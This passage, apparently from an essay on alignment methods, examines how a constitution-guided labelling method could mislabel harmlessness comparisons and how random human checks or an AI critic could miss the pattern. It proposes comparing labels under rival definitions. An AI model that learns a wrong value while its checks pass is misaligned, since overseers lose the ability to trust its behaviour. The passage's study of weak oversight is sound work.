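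Critics have not responded directly to the constitution proposal, but the results of Canavan and colleagues suggest an objection. On political statements, most of their methods followed party leaning even though the prompt asked about factual correctness. A constitution is a longer task description, so even with a careful definition of "harmless", the model might likewise sort replies by how cautious they sound.

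The human check may not catch this, because it is most reliable on cases where everyone agrees, such as honesty being more harmless than lying, and the model already labels those correctly. Suppose 2% of the comparisons resemble the ecstasy question and the model gets all of them backwards, along with 3% of the others. In a random sample of 200, a checker would find about ten mistakes, four of them on comparisons like the ecstasy question. The labels would look 95% accurate, and the checker could easily miss the pattern. Reinforcement learning could then make the mistaken reading far more common in the assistant's replies.

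The checkers may also disagree about those four cases, and then "as intended" has no clear meaning. Wen and colleagues mention scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate difficult work, as one way to do the checking. But an AI critic trained on similar text may apply "harmless" the same way as the model it checks, and so flag no problems.

The objection is strongest against a random check of labels before training. Developers could instead have ICM label the same comparisons under two rival definitions of "harmless" and collect the cases where the labels differ. The people who wrote the constitution would then decide those cases, which is a better use of their time than confirming obvious judgments, such as that lying is harmful. They would also need to examine the assistant's replies after reinforcement learning, since training may have produced kinds of replies that weren't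 in the original comparisons.

This would work for the ecstasy question because people can state both readings. If the two sets of labels came out nearly identical, that would suggest the model was ignoring the definitions. The method offers little protection against a reading that nobody has thought to write down. In that case, the critics are right that a human check could pass while the assistant learned the wrong value.
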